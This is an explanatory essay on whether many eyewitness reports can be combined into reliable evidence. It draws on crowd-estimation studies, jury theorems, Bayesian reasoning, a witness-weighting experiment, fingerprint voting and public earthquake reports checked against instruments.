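# Can mass eyewitness testimony be aggregated into reliable evidence?

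## What adding up witnesses can and cannot do

Eyewitness testimony is a report of an event from someone who was there. Courts, accident investigators and historians rely on it constantly, and sometimes they have hundreds or thousands of reports of a single event. They must then decide whether the reports together deserve more trust than any one of them alone, and if so, how much more. Psychologists study how individual witnesses go wrong, while statisticians and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) examine what happens when someone combines many fallible reports into one answer.

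Two conflicting intuitions about mass testimony are each right about some crowds and badly wrong about others. The first is that a hundred strangers who describe the same thing are unlikely to have all made the same mistake separately. The second is that people misjudge speeds and forget faces, so adding up their accounts only produces more bad evidence. Which intuition is right depends mostly on how the witnesses' errors are related, and simple arithmetic can make this relationship precise.

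### An ox, a jar and a book

The standard example of a crowd getting something right is a weight-guessing contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh as dressed meat, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the remaining 787. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the median (middle) guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

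Both numbers are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found in Galton's working papers a median of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. Galton's draft contained a copying slip, and the attempt to fix it altered the wrong number. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only later in answer to a reader's letter, was 1,197 lb, exactly the true weight.

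The individual guesses were less accurate than their average. Their standard deviation was about 62 lb, a quarter of the competitors guessed 1,162 lb or less, and only one person named the true weight. But the errors were mostly *noise*, which differs at random from witness to witness. If one person guesses 40 lb over and another 35 lb under, their errors nearly cancel in the average. *Bias* is error that pushes witnesses in the same direction. If the ox had looked 50 lb heavier than it was to everybody at the show, the guesses would have clustered around the wrong weight, and averaging them would have given a precise but wrong estimate.

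Galton's crowd also had advantages that most witnesses lack. The entry fee kept jokers away, and many competitors were butchers and farmers. A correspondent complained at the time that Galton had measured expert opinion rather than popular opinion, and *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) revives that objection.

Less expert crowds give mixed results. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 139 students at the University of São Paulo to estimate the length of a paper strip. Their average guess was 22.0 cm, close to the actual 22.4 cm. The same students then guessed the number of pages in a book, averaging 561 when it had 784. In a separate test, 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar, averaging 531 when it held 636.

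Because the guesses about the jar were biased, averaging more of them eventually made a close answer less likely. Nobre and Fontanari drew random subgroups from the 105 guesses and checked how often a subgroup's average came within 5% of the truth. Groups of five did best, at 14%. The chance fell for larger groups, and the average of twenty or more guesses was less likely to be that close than a single guess picked at random. Random errors in a small group sometimes happened to offset the bias, but in a large group they largely cancelled each other out and left the bias in place. For the paper strip, the chance of a close answer rose with the size of the group.

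Largely the same students judged both lengths and books, but they had little bias about lengths and a lot about books, so they weren't a reliable or an unreliable crowd in general. The strip was close to a hand span, a length they probably knew. A crowd of witnesses can also be reliable on one detail and not on another.

### The error of an average

Call the true value T. Suppose witness number i reports

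xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where b is the bias, the same for everyone, and eᵢ is that witness's remaining error. The eᵢ average out to zero in the long run and have variance σ² (the square of their standard deviation). Two witnesses are *independent* if, once the truth is fixed, one report carries no further information about the other. When they are not independent, the correlation ρ measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Assume for simplicity that ρ is the same for every pair.

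The average of n reports misses the truth by b plus the average of the eᵢ. Square that miss and take its expected value. The cross-term drops out, since the eᵢ have mean zero, and what remains is b² plus the variance of the averaged eᵢ. That variance contains n terms of size σ², one for each witness, and n(n−1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

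So the full result is:

**mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]**

Adding witnesses shrinks (1−ρ)σ²/n towards zero, but b² and ρσ² stay the same because they don't depend on n, the number of witnesses.

The term ρσ² is the variance of a random error that all the witnesses share. Some common influence on the day pushes all their estimates up or down by the same amount. This counts as correlated error rather than bias because the influence might have pushed the other way on another day. An investigator with only one event to study usually can't tell the two apart, and for that event the difference hardly matters, since everyone is off by the same amount either way.

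The scatter of the reports around their own average reflects only the unshared part of the error, (1−ρ)σ². For a given σ², then, witnesses agree more closely when their errors have more in common. Close agreement might mean that they all saw well or that they all made the same mistake, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

The guesses in Galton's contest had a standard deviation of 62 lb. With no bias and fully independent errors, the mean of 787 such guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb. If the correlation between errors, ρ, were 0.1, the typical miss would be nearly 20 lb. The mean was exactly right, which suggests that the competitors shared very little error, though one contest can't rule out luck.

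### What a thousand witnesses are worth

The same formula yields a way of discounting a crowd. Leave bias aside and ask how many fully independent witnesses would give an average as precise as the one at hand. Independent witnesses numbering m have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n] and solving for m gives the *effective number* of witnesses:

m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) give the formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and remark that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can supply "tend to be remarkably low". As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is ten, and a thousand witnesses are worth 9.9 independent ones.

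| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 witnesses are worth | 100 are worth | 1,000 are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The row for 0.01 is the most worrying because nobody comparing two witnesses would notice a correlation that small. It does almost no harm in a group of ten, but it removes nine-tenths of the information in a crowd of a thousand.

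Researchers have measured ρ mostly for experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average, which would make the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies the paper cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because they are correlations between forecasts rather than between errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are all tracking the truth. Bystanders scattered around a field probably share less than colleagues working from the same information, but ρ would have to be far lower for a crowd of thousands to count as thousands of independent witnesses.

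The pattern of the correlation matters as well as its size. Suppose a thousand witnesses come from a hundred families of ten. Within each family, the members have talked until they all tell the same story, but the families have had no contact with one another. The thousand witnesses then provide exactly as much evidence as a hundred independent ones. Adding another hundred such families raises the total to two hundred, and it can keep rising without limit because the average correlation falls as the crowd grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result. Under some mild conditions, a very large group still converges on the truth if the average covariance between its members (their correlation scaled by the size of their errors) becomes small. Local gossip can satisfy that condition. A *common cue* is anything the witnesses share that can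 produce the same report whether or not the report is true. If such a cue reaches the entire crowd, the condition fails, because each new witness has the same error as the rest.

### Better than one person, and still wrong

Averaging is still reasonable. Under the formula, the average of n witnesses never has a larger expected squared error than a single witness picked at random, which is b² + σ², whatever the values of b and ρ.

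Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, show that the advantage of averaging holds even when members differ in bias, in spread and in how their judgments correlate. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn from it, where the draw may favour the more skilled. Crowds nearly always pass this test. Averaging is usually also better than picking the best member, unless that person can be identified with certainty, because the noise that averaging removes outweighs the bias that it keeps. The most useful person to add is someone whose errors run opposite to everyone else's. A less skilled judge who errs differently can therefore improve the crowd more than a skilled one whose errors resemble those of the other members.

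But "wise" here means more accurate than a member of the crowd. When Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which the bettors were systematically biased, the crowd was not particularly accurate but still met their definition of wise. The students' combined estimate for the candy jar beat 70% of their individual guesses but was off by 105 candies, and the size of that error matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a crowd.

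In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), Reia and Fontanari think that even the relative advantage gets too much praise. They took 8,650 sets of professional economists' forecasts of American economic indicators and counted how often the average came closer to the outcome than the individuals did. The average beat every individual in 1.7% of cases and most of them in 66.8%. They then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses scattered just as widely but centred on the truth. The average then beat everyone in 16.3% of cases and most in 99.8%. They argue that the popular picture of crowd wisdom fits the simulated crowd and survives because of selective attention, since people retell the story of the ox and forget the story of the book. They add that a median almost inevitably beats about half the crowd, because if the truth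 lies above the median, everyone below the median did worse.

This conflicts less with Davis-Stober and colleagues than it seems to. Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, which come from lone individuals, while a headcount leaves out the size of the misses. In one of the economists' forecasts, 85% of the individuals beat the average, partly because four of the 39 forecasts were wildly wrong. Averaging is also less likely to help economic forecasters, because they read the same data and miss the same surprises. The average is still a better choice than one individual picked blindly. But the complaint about selective attention is sound, because a famous success is little evidence of how often crowds succeed, and the same caution applies to famous crowds of witnesses.

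### Majorities, and evidence that everyone shares

Witnesses are often asked to choose between answers rather than estimate a number, for example whether the driver stopped, or whether there was one shot or two. The usual way to combine such reports is *majority rule*, which means accepting the answer that most witnesses give. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about majority rule, his jury theorem, in 1785. If each person is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the majority's reliability increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

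If each witness is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. A coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time behaves the same way. Heads may come up less than half the time over a few tosses, but over many tosses the proportion settles near 60%. A large group also amplifies a tendency to be wrong. If each witness is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

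Adding up testimony depends on the witnesses being independent, and people who have never met or spoken can seem independent when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that people who don't influence one another are still correlated if common causes act on them, such as shared evidence, a shared way of looking at things, or heat and noise. One person's error is then evidence that circumstances were misleading, which makes it more likely that the next person erred too.

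An average success rate of 60% can hide situations in which most witnesses are wrong. Suppose that in three-quarters of situations each witness has a 70% chance of being right, and in the remaining quarter something misleads everyone and the chance drops to 30%. The average is still 60%, but the majority of 101 witnesses would be right only about 75% of the time, because it is almost always right in the good situations and almost always wrong in the bad ones. A million witnesses would do no better. The encyclopedia's summary is that "the group cannot beat the facts". *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) reaches the corresponding result for numerical estimates combined by the median: if people tend to be competent, larger groups do better but remain fallible at any size.

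An earlier model explains why most clearly. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's theorem assumes each juror has separate access to the truth. Real jurors all see the same body of evidence and can learn what happened only through it. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror will find the hair persuasive, and a larger jury will be more reliably persuaded by it.

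In their model, the facts produce a body of evidence that usually points the right way. Each juror then reads that evidence, with a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the facts alone. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and then learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would have strong reason to think that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh would vote to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not change your prediction of the eleventh.

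Enlarging the jury therefore reduces the effect of jurors' errors in reading the evidence, but it cannot correct evidence that is itself misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 88% of the time, and no jury of any size gets past 90%. Earlier models of dependent voters had mostly found that dependence only makes a crowd take longer to become certain of the right answer. In this model, a large crowd's verdict instead shows an observer what the evidence leads people to say, whether or not it is true.

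Eyewitnesses fall between Condorcet's independent jurors and real jurors, who all hear the same testimony. Each witness saw the event separately and from a different place, which is an advantage over a jury. But they may have looked through the same fog, or read the same newspaper before anyone took their statements. How much their combined testimony can establish depends on how far such shared influences shaped their reports.

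### How far testimony should move a belief

Someone who has heard the testimony wants to know how probable the claim is given what the witnesses say, which is a slightly different question from how often a crowd gets things right. Answering it takes two more quantities. The *prior* is the probability given to the claim before hearing the testimony. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the claim after the testimony are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

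Suppose an unlit boat enters a harbour on one night in a hundred, and people on the quay keep watch. If a boat comes in, each watcher has an 80% chance of reporting it. If none does, each has a 10% chance of reporting one. A single report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8. It raises the odds of a boat from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. If the watchers are independent, the ratios multiply, so two reports bring the probability to 39%, three to 84%, and four to almost 98%. The intuition that "they can't all be wrong" rests on this arithmetic, which is sound as long as the watchers are independent.

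A common cue changes this result. On 2% of the nights without a boat, a large log drifts past, and in the dark each watcher has the same 80% chance of reporting a boat as when one is there. Three agreeing reports now raise the probability of a boat to about 32% instead of 84%. If 800 of a thousand watchers report a boat, the probability rises only to 34%. Their reports establish beyond doubt that something boat-like floated past, but not whether it was a boat or a log. Log nights are about twice as common as boat nights, so the odds remain about two to one against a boat.

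Dietrich and List derive this ceiling in general. With a prior r, however large and however unanimous the jury, the probability of guilt can't rise above

1 / [1 + ((1−r)/r) × ((1−p₀)/p₁)]

where p₁ is the chance that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and 1−p₀ is the chance that it points to guilt when the defendant is innocent. With an even prior and evidence that points the right way 90% of the time in both cases, the limit is 90%. A court that demanded 95% could then never convict, not even, as they put it, on the unanimous vote of "a ten-million-member jury".

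In the harbour case, the most important number was the 2% chance of a cue good enough to fool everyone. Counting witnesses cannot reveal that chance, so someone has to find out about logs.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared errors can arise at every stage between the event and the written statement. Dusk, glare, distance or an optical illusion has a similar effect on everyone standing in the same place. People who have heard what they are about to see tend to interpret an ambiguous sight in the same way. When witnesses then talk to each other, one person's account can enter another's memory and feel like something the second person saw, which psychologists call *memory conformity*. An investigator can also introduce a shared error by asking everyone the same leading question or showing them all a lineup in which the suspect stands out.

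The last source is who comes forward, and it needs no misleading cue or contact between witnesses. If ten thousand people hear a firework and one in a hundred takes it for a gunshot, the police may get a hundred calls about a gunshot and none from the 9,900 people who recognized the firework. The callers are honest, most of them have never met, and they all agree.

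## A filmed quarrel: reconstructing an event from conflicting reports

Witnesses to the same event usually disagree about some of it. The commission that investigated President Kennedy's assassination had reports from more than 500 people. Most of those at the scene thought there had been three shots, but others heard two, four, five or six. Nearly half placed the gunman in the Texas School Book Depository, and about a fifth on a grassy knoll nearby. Majority rule would settle such conflicts by giving each witness one vote, even though some witnesses know more than others. A person who was watching the right window would count for no more than someone looking the other way.

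Giving better-informed witnesses more weight is an obvious improvement, but an investigator who doesn't know what happened can't easily tell who they are. In *Extracting the Truth From Conflicting Eyewitness Reports*, Waubert de Puiseau, Aßfalg and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. A detective with conflicting statements is in much the same position as an anthropologist in an unfamiliar community, who doesn't know the right answers to questions about its customs and whose informants vary in how much they know.

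### Two views of a quarrel

The researchers asked 30 students at the University of Mannheim to watch a ten-minute film of a walk through a German city and to look out for a well-known coffeehouse brand. After about seven minutes, the walker came across a man and a woman quarrelling. The man pushed and grabbed the woman, she fought back, and bystanders stepped in. Half the students saw the quarrel filmed from a first-floor window, with the couple facing the camera and their words audible. The other half saw it filmed at street level by a camera hidden in a bag. In this version the couple had their backs turned, passers-by blocked the view, and only fragments of the couple's speech were audible.

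The students then took a surprise test of 110 yes-or-no questions about the quarrel, such as whether the man wore glasses. Those with the clear view got 79% right and those with the poor view 71%.

Since a coin would get 50%, these scores include many lucky guesses. The researchers separate knowledge from guessing with two numbers for each witness. With probability D, the witness's *competence*, the witness knows the answer. Otherwise the witness guesses, and says "yes" with probability g. When the right answer is "yes", the chance of a "yes" (a hit) is

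H = D + (1−D)g

and when the right answer is "no", the chance of a mistaken "yes" (a false alarm) is

F = (1−D)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = H − F, and then g = F/(1−D). Students with the clear view had an average D of 0.57 and g of 0.58, so a typical one would say "yes" to 82% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 25% of those whose correct answer was "no". With the poor view, the average D was 0.42 and g was almost the same.

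In this model, all errors are bad guesses, so it doesn't account for a witness who clearly remembers something that didn't happen.

### Estimating competence without the answers

Calculating H and F requires the correct answers, which a detective doesn't have, so the method uses agreement between witnesses instead. Two people who both know an answer will give the same one, while two who are guessing will agree only by chance.

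The calculation is easiest if guessers say "yes" half the time and all the questions are equally hard. Each witness is then right with probability (1+D)/2. Two witnesses with competences D₁ and D₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 + D₁D₂)/2

Doubling their rate of agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product D₁D₂. A single product can't reveal which of the two knows more. But a third witness supplies two more products, and the three together are enough:

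D₁² = (D₁D₂)(D₁D₃) / (D₂D₃)

Suppose five people saw the quarrel, two from close by and three from far away. The near witnesses agree with each other on 82% of the questions. A near and a far witness agree on 54%, and two far witnesses on 50.5%, barely more than two coins would. The corresponding products are 0.64, 0.08 and 0.01. Applying the formula to the two near witnesses and one far one gives D² = 0.64 × 0.08/0.08 for a near witness, so D is 0.8. Dividing 0.08 by 0.8 gives a far witness's competence, 0.1. (With only a hundred or so questions, chance would blur the agreement rates, and the real estimates would be rougher.)

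Suppose that both near witnesses say the man wore glasses and all three far witnesses say he didn't. Majority rule gives "no glasses", three votes to two. But a near witness is right 90% of the time, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the two together have a ratio of 81. A far witness is right only 55% of the time, so each of their reports has a ratio of about 1.2, and the three together have a ratio of about 1.8 in favour of no glasses. The five reports together favour glasses by about 44 to 1. If glasses and no glasses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he wore them is now 98%.

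Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues used a version called the general Condorcet model, which drops both simplifications. It lets witnesses differ in how readily they guess "yes" and questions differ in how hard they are. A computer finds the combination of correct answers, competences, guessing habits and difficulties that best accounts for the 30 students' answers to 110 questions, without any information about what the film showed.

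### How much the weighting helped

The method was good at identifying the better witnesses. Its estimates of each witness's competence correlated at 0.84 with those calculated from the true answers. Police and courts more often judge witnesses by their confidence, which can be a weaker guide. *Eyewitness memory of a supermarket robbery* describes 14 witnesses to a real armed robbery, whose accounts researchers checked against security camera footage. After three months, about 84% of what the witnesses recalled was correct, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.38.

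The weighted method had a smaller advantage in reconstructing the quarrel itself. With all 30 witnesses, it got 83.6% of the answers right and majority rule got 80.9%, or 92 questions against 89 (counting a tied vote as half right). The researchers also drew 2,500 random groups of each size from 4 to 15. The weighted method did better at every size, and its lead grew because it improved with more witnesses while majority rule stayed about the same. Ties also hurt majority rule in the even-numbered groups. Small groups matter in practice. In an Australian survey that the paper cites, about half of the crimes students had seen had at least four witnesses.

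Both results are poor by the standard of Condorcet's theorem. The average student was right 75% of the time. If 30 independent witnesses each had a 75% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right on more than 99% of them, not 81%. But the questions varied in difficulty. Every student got the easiest ones right, while only two of the 30 (7%) got the hardest right. Guessing can't plausibly explain that. If 30 people guess independently and each has a 60% chance of being wrong, 28 or more will be wrong about once in 20,000 tries. Something in the film, or in what the students expected to see, must have led nearly all of them to the same mistake.

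The weighted method can't detect such a mistake, because near-unanimous error and near-unanimous knowledge look alike in the table of answers. It classed some of the hardest questions as easy. Its probabilities were also far too high. They averaged 96% for its chosen answers, which would mean four or five errors in 110 questions, but it made 18. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues count the high probabilities as an advantage over majority rule, where on average 81% of the witnesses backed the winning answer. But the majority was right almost exactly 81% of the time, so its share of the witnesses was, on average, a better guide to accuracy.

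### When agreement is not knowledge

The method assumes that witnesses who agree do so because they know the answer. The paper lists several things that would break this assumption: stereotypes and expectations about how such events usually go, conversation between witnesses, leading questions, misinformation and deliberate lying. It recommends interviewing witnesses separately with neutral questions, ideally before they have seen news reports.

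All of these would also mislead a majority vote, but weighting can make the damage worse. Suppose the three far witnesses in the example all repeat the same newspaper story, which is wrong on half the questions. They would agree with one another on everything, while the near witnesses would agree with them only half the time. Weighting would then rate the three newspaper readers as the most competent witnesses, treat the newspaper's version as the truth, and give almost no weight to the two people who actually saw the quarrel.

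Witnesses' expectations are harder to exclude than the influence of newspapers, because witnesses bring them to the scene. Psychologists call a person's idea of how a familiar kind of event unfolds a *script*. In the doctoral thesis *On the Assessment of Witnesses' Memory for Events*, Waubert de Puiseau (2016) tested the effect of scripts with 102 statements about a filmed crime, some consistent with the script for such crimes and some contrary to it. Witnesses were most overconfident where the crime had departed from the script, and they gave wrong answers there with more confidence than a guess would justify. For instance, if a robber carried a knife, a false statement that he had a gun may feel familiar from other robberies. People learn their scripts from many of the same films and news stories, so a script can be a common cue even for witnesses who have never met.

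### Witnesses who differ more

In the quarrel study, the students' competence was fairly similar despite the two camera angles, so the weighted method had few differences in competence to use. The thesis therefore includes a larger experiment in which 121 people watched a staged bank robbery and judged 128 statements about it. For one group, the researchers varied how much the film showed, how much else viewers had to keep in mind, and how much interfered with their recall. Everyone in the other group watched and answered under the same middling conditions. Individuals averaged 64% correct in the varied condition and 61% in the uniform one.

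The researchers then drew 67 pairs of groups at each of three sizes. Each pair had one varied and one uniform group with nearly the same average competence. Both ways of combining reports always beat the average individual. Majority rule did about equally well with varied and uniform groups, but the weighted method was about five percentage points more accurate with the varied ones. The table shows how often the weighted method beat majority rule.

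| Group size | Similar competence | Varied competence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 of 67 groups | 49 of 67 groups |
| 20 | 26 of 67 | 63 of 67 |
| 40 | 9 of 67 | 57 of 67 |

With 40 similar witnesses, majority rule did at least as well as the weighted method in 58 groups out of 67. This is probably because the method has to estimate its weights, and when witnesses are about equally reliable, errors in those estimates do more harm than the weighting does good. The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because groups of 40 drawn from pools of 54 and 67 people share many members, but the pattern is plausible. People at a real crime scene differ more in distance, eyesight and attention than students at identical monitors do, so weighting should help more there, provided that nothing besides the event itself makes them agree.

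### Four memories of one face

Witnesses' descriptions of a face are harder to combine than their answers to a list of questions. Police may ask a witness to build a composite, a picture made from a stock of noses, eyes and other features. Bruce, Ness and colleagues (2002), in *Four heads are better than one*, blended the composites of four witnesses into a single image. They reasoned that different witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so if one made the nose too long and another made the jaw too wide, both errors should fade in the blend, much as the errors did in Galton's average.

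In the more realistic experiment, 16 volunteers each watched a 30-second film of a woman they didn't know and then built a composite from memory, which produced four composites for each of four women. Other people rated the likenesses from 1 to 10. Individual composites averaged 4.25, and blends of the four composites of each woman averaged 5.4. The best individual composite of each woman averaged 5.5, so the blend was about as good as the best witness's composite, and an investigator would have no way of knowing which witness that was. In an earlier experiment with photographs of men, giving more weight to composites whose makers were more confident in them made no difference.

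The blends helped with identification too, though the results were still poor. The researchers gave 64 volunteers the composites and asked them to find each woman among six photographs, or say she wasn't there.

| What the volunteers saw | Correct | Chose a wrong face |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of four composites | 41% | 48% |
| Best single composite | 27% | 66% |
| Worst single composite | 28% | 68% |
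| All four composites side by side | 21% | 75% |

The four rates of correct answers did not differ significantly, although the blend did better than the average of the other three conditions. When the woman was absent, 59% of the people using the blend still picked somebody. Averaging also has a particular drawback with faces. Bruce and colleagues note that a blend tends to look more ordinary than the composites that went into it. If all four witnesses remember a crooked nose as a little straighter than it was, the blend will also have the straighter nose.

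British police guidelines at the time forbade making a composite with several witnesses, on the grounds that they would contaminate one another's memories. Bruce and colleagues reply that police could prevent this by having each witness build a composite alone, then merging copies and keeping the originals as evidence.

Having several photographs of a stranger can also make that person easier to find. Mileva and Burton (2019), in *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, had 50 students look for people in two-minute security camera clips from a busy railway station. The students did better with three identity photographs of the person than with one. Mileva and Burton cite another experiment in which varied photographs helped people match faces more than similar ones did. Similar photographs tend to share lighting, hairstyle and expression, so a second one adds little, as does a second witness who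 makes the same errors as the first.

### Fingerprints and the effect of a vote

Blending averages the witnesses' errors. A yes-or-no judgement needs a vote instead, which can amplify a shared bias that averaging would leave unchanged. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020) gave 48 pairs of fingerprints to 36 professional examiners from Australian police forces and to 36 novices. In half the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other half were close lookalikes, which the researchers found by searching a national database of about 67 million prints. Each person had 20 seconds for most pairs and unlimited time for four. The researchers then combined the judgements by majority rule.

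These are the results without a time limit:

| | Said "same" when the prints matched | Said "same" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 85% | 2.8% |
| Three experts | 96% | 0% |
| One novice | 76% | 60% |
| Three novices | 79% | 79% |

Voting eliminated the experts' false matches but increased the novices'. The novices' rate rose by 19 points in the paper's results, although its abstract gives the increase as up to 11%. A single novice's "same" was weak evidence of a match, with a likelihood ratio of 76/60, or about 1.3. Trios of novices said "same" equally often whether or not the prints matched, so their verdicts were not evidence either way.

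The arithmetic explains why a vote can help one group and harm another. Suppose each of three people wrongly says "same" with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if all three are wrong, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1−p). Together these make

3p² − 2p³

An individual expert has a 2.8% chance of error, so the chance of a wrong majority in a group of three is about 0.2%. An individual novice has a 60% chance of error, which raises the chance of a wrong majority to 65%, and it would rise further in larger groups. The novices had no contact with one another, but they all tended to see similar prints as the same, and a majority vote records which way the group leaned but not how slightly.

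The novice trios did even worse than the predicted 65%, but the difference may be due to chance. Only three novices judged each pair without a time limit, so the 79% comes from just 24 trios.

With 20 seconds per pair, individual novices called 50% of the lookalikes a match, and groups of up to 35 did no better. The formula gives the same result, because when p is 0.5 the majority is also wrong half the time. The 50% could also be an average of some lookalikes that fool most people and others that fool few, in which case larger groups would again do no better overall. Voting did help the timed novices recognize genuine matches, raising their success rate from 71% by up to 19 percentage points.

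The timed experts improved on both kinds of pair, and their gains levelled off at about nine people. Tangen and colleagues also tried following the most confident examiner in each group, or the one with the most years of experience. Both rules did better than a single expert but worse than a simple majority.

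## Earthquakes and fireballs: public reports checked against instruments

Psychologists who test witnesses with a film can check the answers against it, but such checks are seldom possible for real events. Earthquakes and fireballs (very bright meteors) are exceptions because many untrained people report them and instruments often record them too. Scientists can compare the reports with the instrument records across many events to find out how far off the public usually is, and in which direction.

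### Scoring an earthquake

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs "Did You Feel It?", a website where anyone who has been through an earthquake can fill in a questionnaire. It opened in California in 1999 and worldwide in 2004. It has received more than eight million responses, according to *The Intensity Gap* (Knodel, Wald and colleagues, 2025).

The questionnaire measures intensity, which is how strongly the ground shook at a particular place. Magnitude, the number in most news reports, measures the size of the earthquake itself and has a single value. According to the USGS, the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California had a magnitude of 6.7, but its intensity ranged from 9 (violent) near the epicentre to 5 (moderate) some 60 to 200 miles away and 1 (not felt) farther off.

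The USGS doesn't ask anyone to judge the intensity. It uses the answers to eight questions about things people can notice without training, and turns each answer into a number. Software averages the answers to each question over everyone in an area, multiplies each average by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Here is the calculation for an invented neighbourhood:

| Question | Possible score | Weight | Average answer | Weighted |
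|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you feel it? | 0–1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| How strong was the shaking? | 0–5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| How did you react? | 0–5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Was it difficult to stand or walk? | 0–1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Did objects rattle, topple or fall? | 0–1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Did pictures move? | 0–1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Did furniture slide or topple? | 0–1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Was there damage to the building? | 0–3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
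| **Sum** | | | | **14.3** |

The intensity is then

3.40 × ln(sum) − 4.38

which comes to 4.7 here. Because of the logarithm, doubling the sum always adds about 2.4 units. The result can't exceed 9, and it is at least 2 wherever anyone felt anything. Seismologists chose the formula so that its results would match, on average, the intensities that experts had assigned to the same communities by older methods.

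Averaging each question separately lets witnesses fill gaps in one another's reports. A person with no pictures on the wall leaves that question blank, and blanks are left out of the average. But Quitoriano and Wald (2020) point out in *USGS "Did You Feel It?"* that one person's answer may then represent a whole area. If nobody in the invented neighbourhood had answered the question about pictures, a single new "yes" would raise the intensity by about half a unit.

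### Checking the scores against seismometers

People on the same street can feel the same earthquake differently, depending on the building, the floor and what they were doing. Quitoriano and Wald cite research that put the variation from such circumstances at about 0.6 intensity units. The USGS collects these details but doesn't correct for them, assuming their effects average out. If 0.6 is the standard deviation and people's circumstances are unrelated, averaging nine reports would reduce the error to 0.2 units, and averaging 36 would reduce it to 0.1. If everyone in the area lives in the same kind of tower block, much of the error is shared, and more reports won't reduce that part.

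Larger map blocks include more reports but blur real differences in shaking. The USGS therefore produces maps with both 1 km and 10 km blocks. Software discards any block whose intensity differs by more than three units from the value expected for the earthquake's magnitude and distance.

The resulting intensities agree well with instruments. Atkinson and Wald (2007) called them "a surprisingly good measure of earthquake ground motion" and wrote that the data "make up in quantity what they may lack in scientific quality". Quitoriano and Wald compared the public's reports of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Puerto Rico with recorded accelerations and found that they fitted quite well. *Probabilistic Relationships between Ground-Motion Parameters and Modified Mercalli Intensity in California* (Worden, Wald and Rhoades, 2012) covers earthquakes of magnitude 3.0 to 7.3. Of the single measures of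 ground motion, intensity followed peak ground speed most closely.

Only a few reports are needed for each area. Quitoriano, Worden and colleagues (2025) compared public reports with shaking maps that were well constrained by seismometer data. Their results appear in *Guidelines on Using (Uncertain) Macroseismic Data in ShakeMap*, an abstract for a conference poster that was later withdrawn. In areas with one or two responses, intensities were more uncertain and, on average, too high. Both the scatter and the bias shrank as responses accumulated. The analysis supported the USGS's earlier rule of thumb, which required three responses before an area's intensity was used in the official shaking maps.

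Some of this agreement results from the method, because seismologists use the public's reports to work out how to convert seismometer readings of acceleration and speed into intensities. If people everywhere exaggerated by the same amount, their reports would match the converted readings anyway. The agreement is still informative because one conversion has to work for many earthquakes and places, and it would fail if people's exaggeration varied widely from one earthquake to the next.

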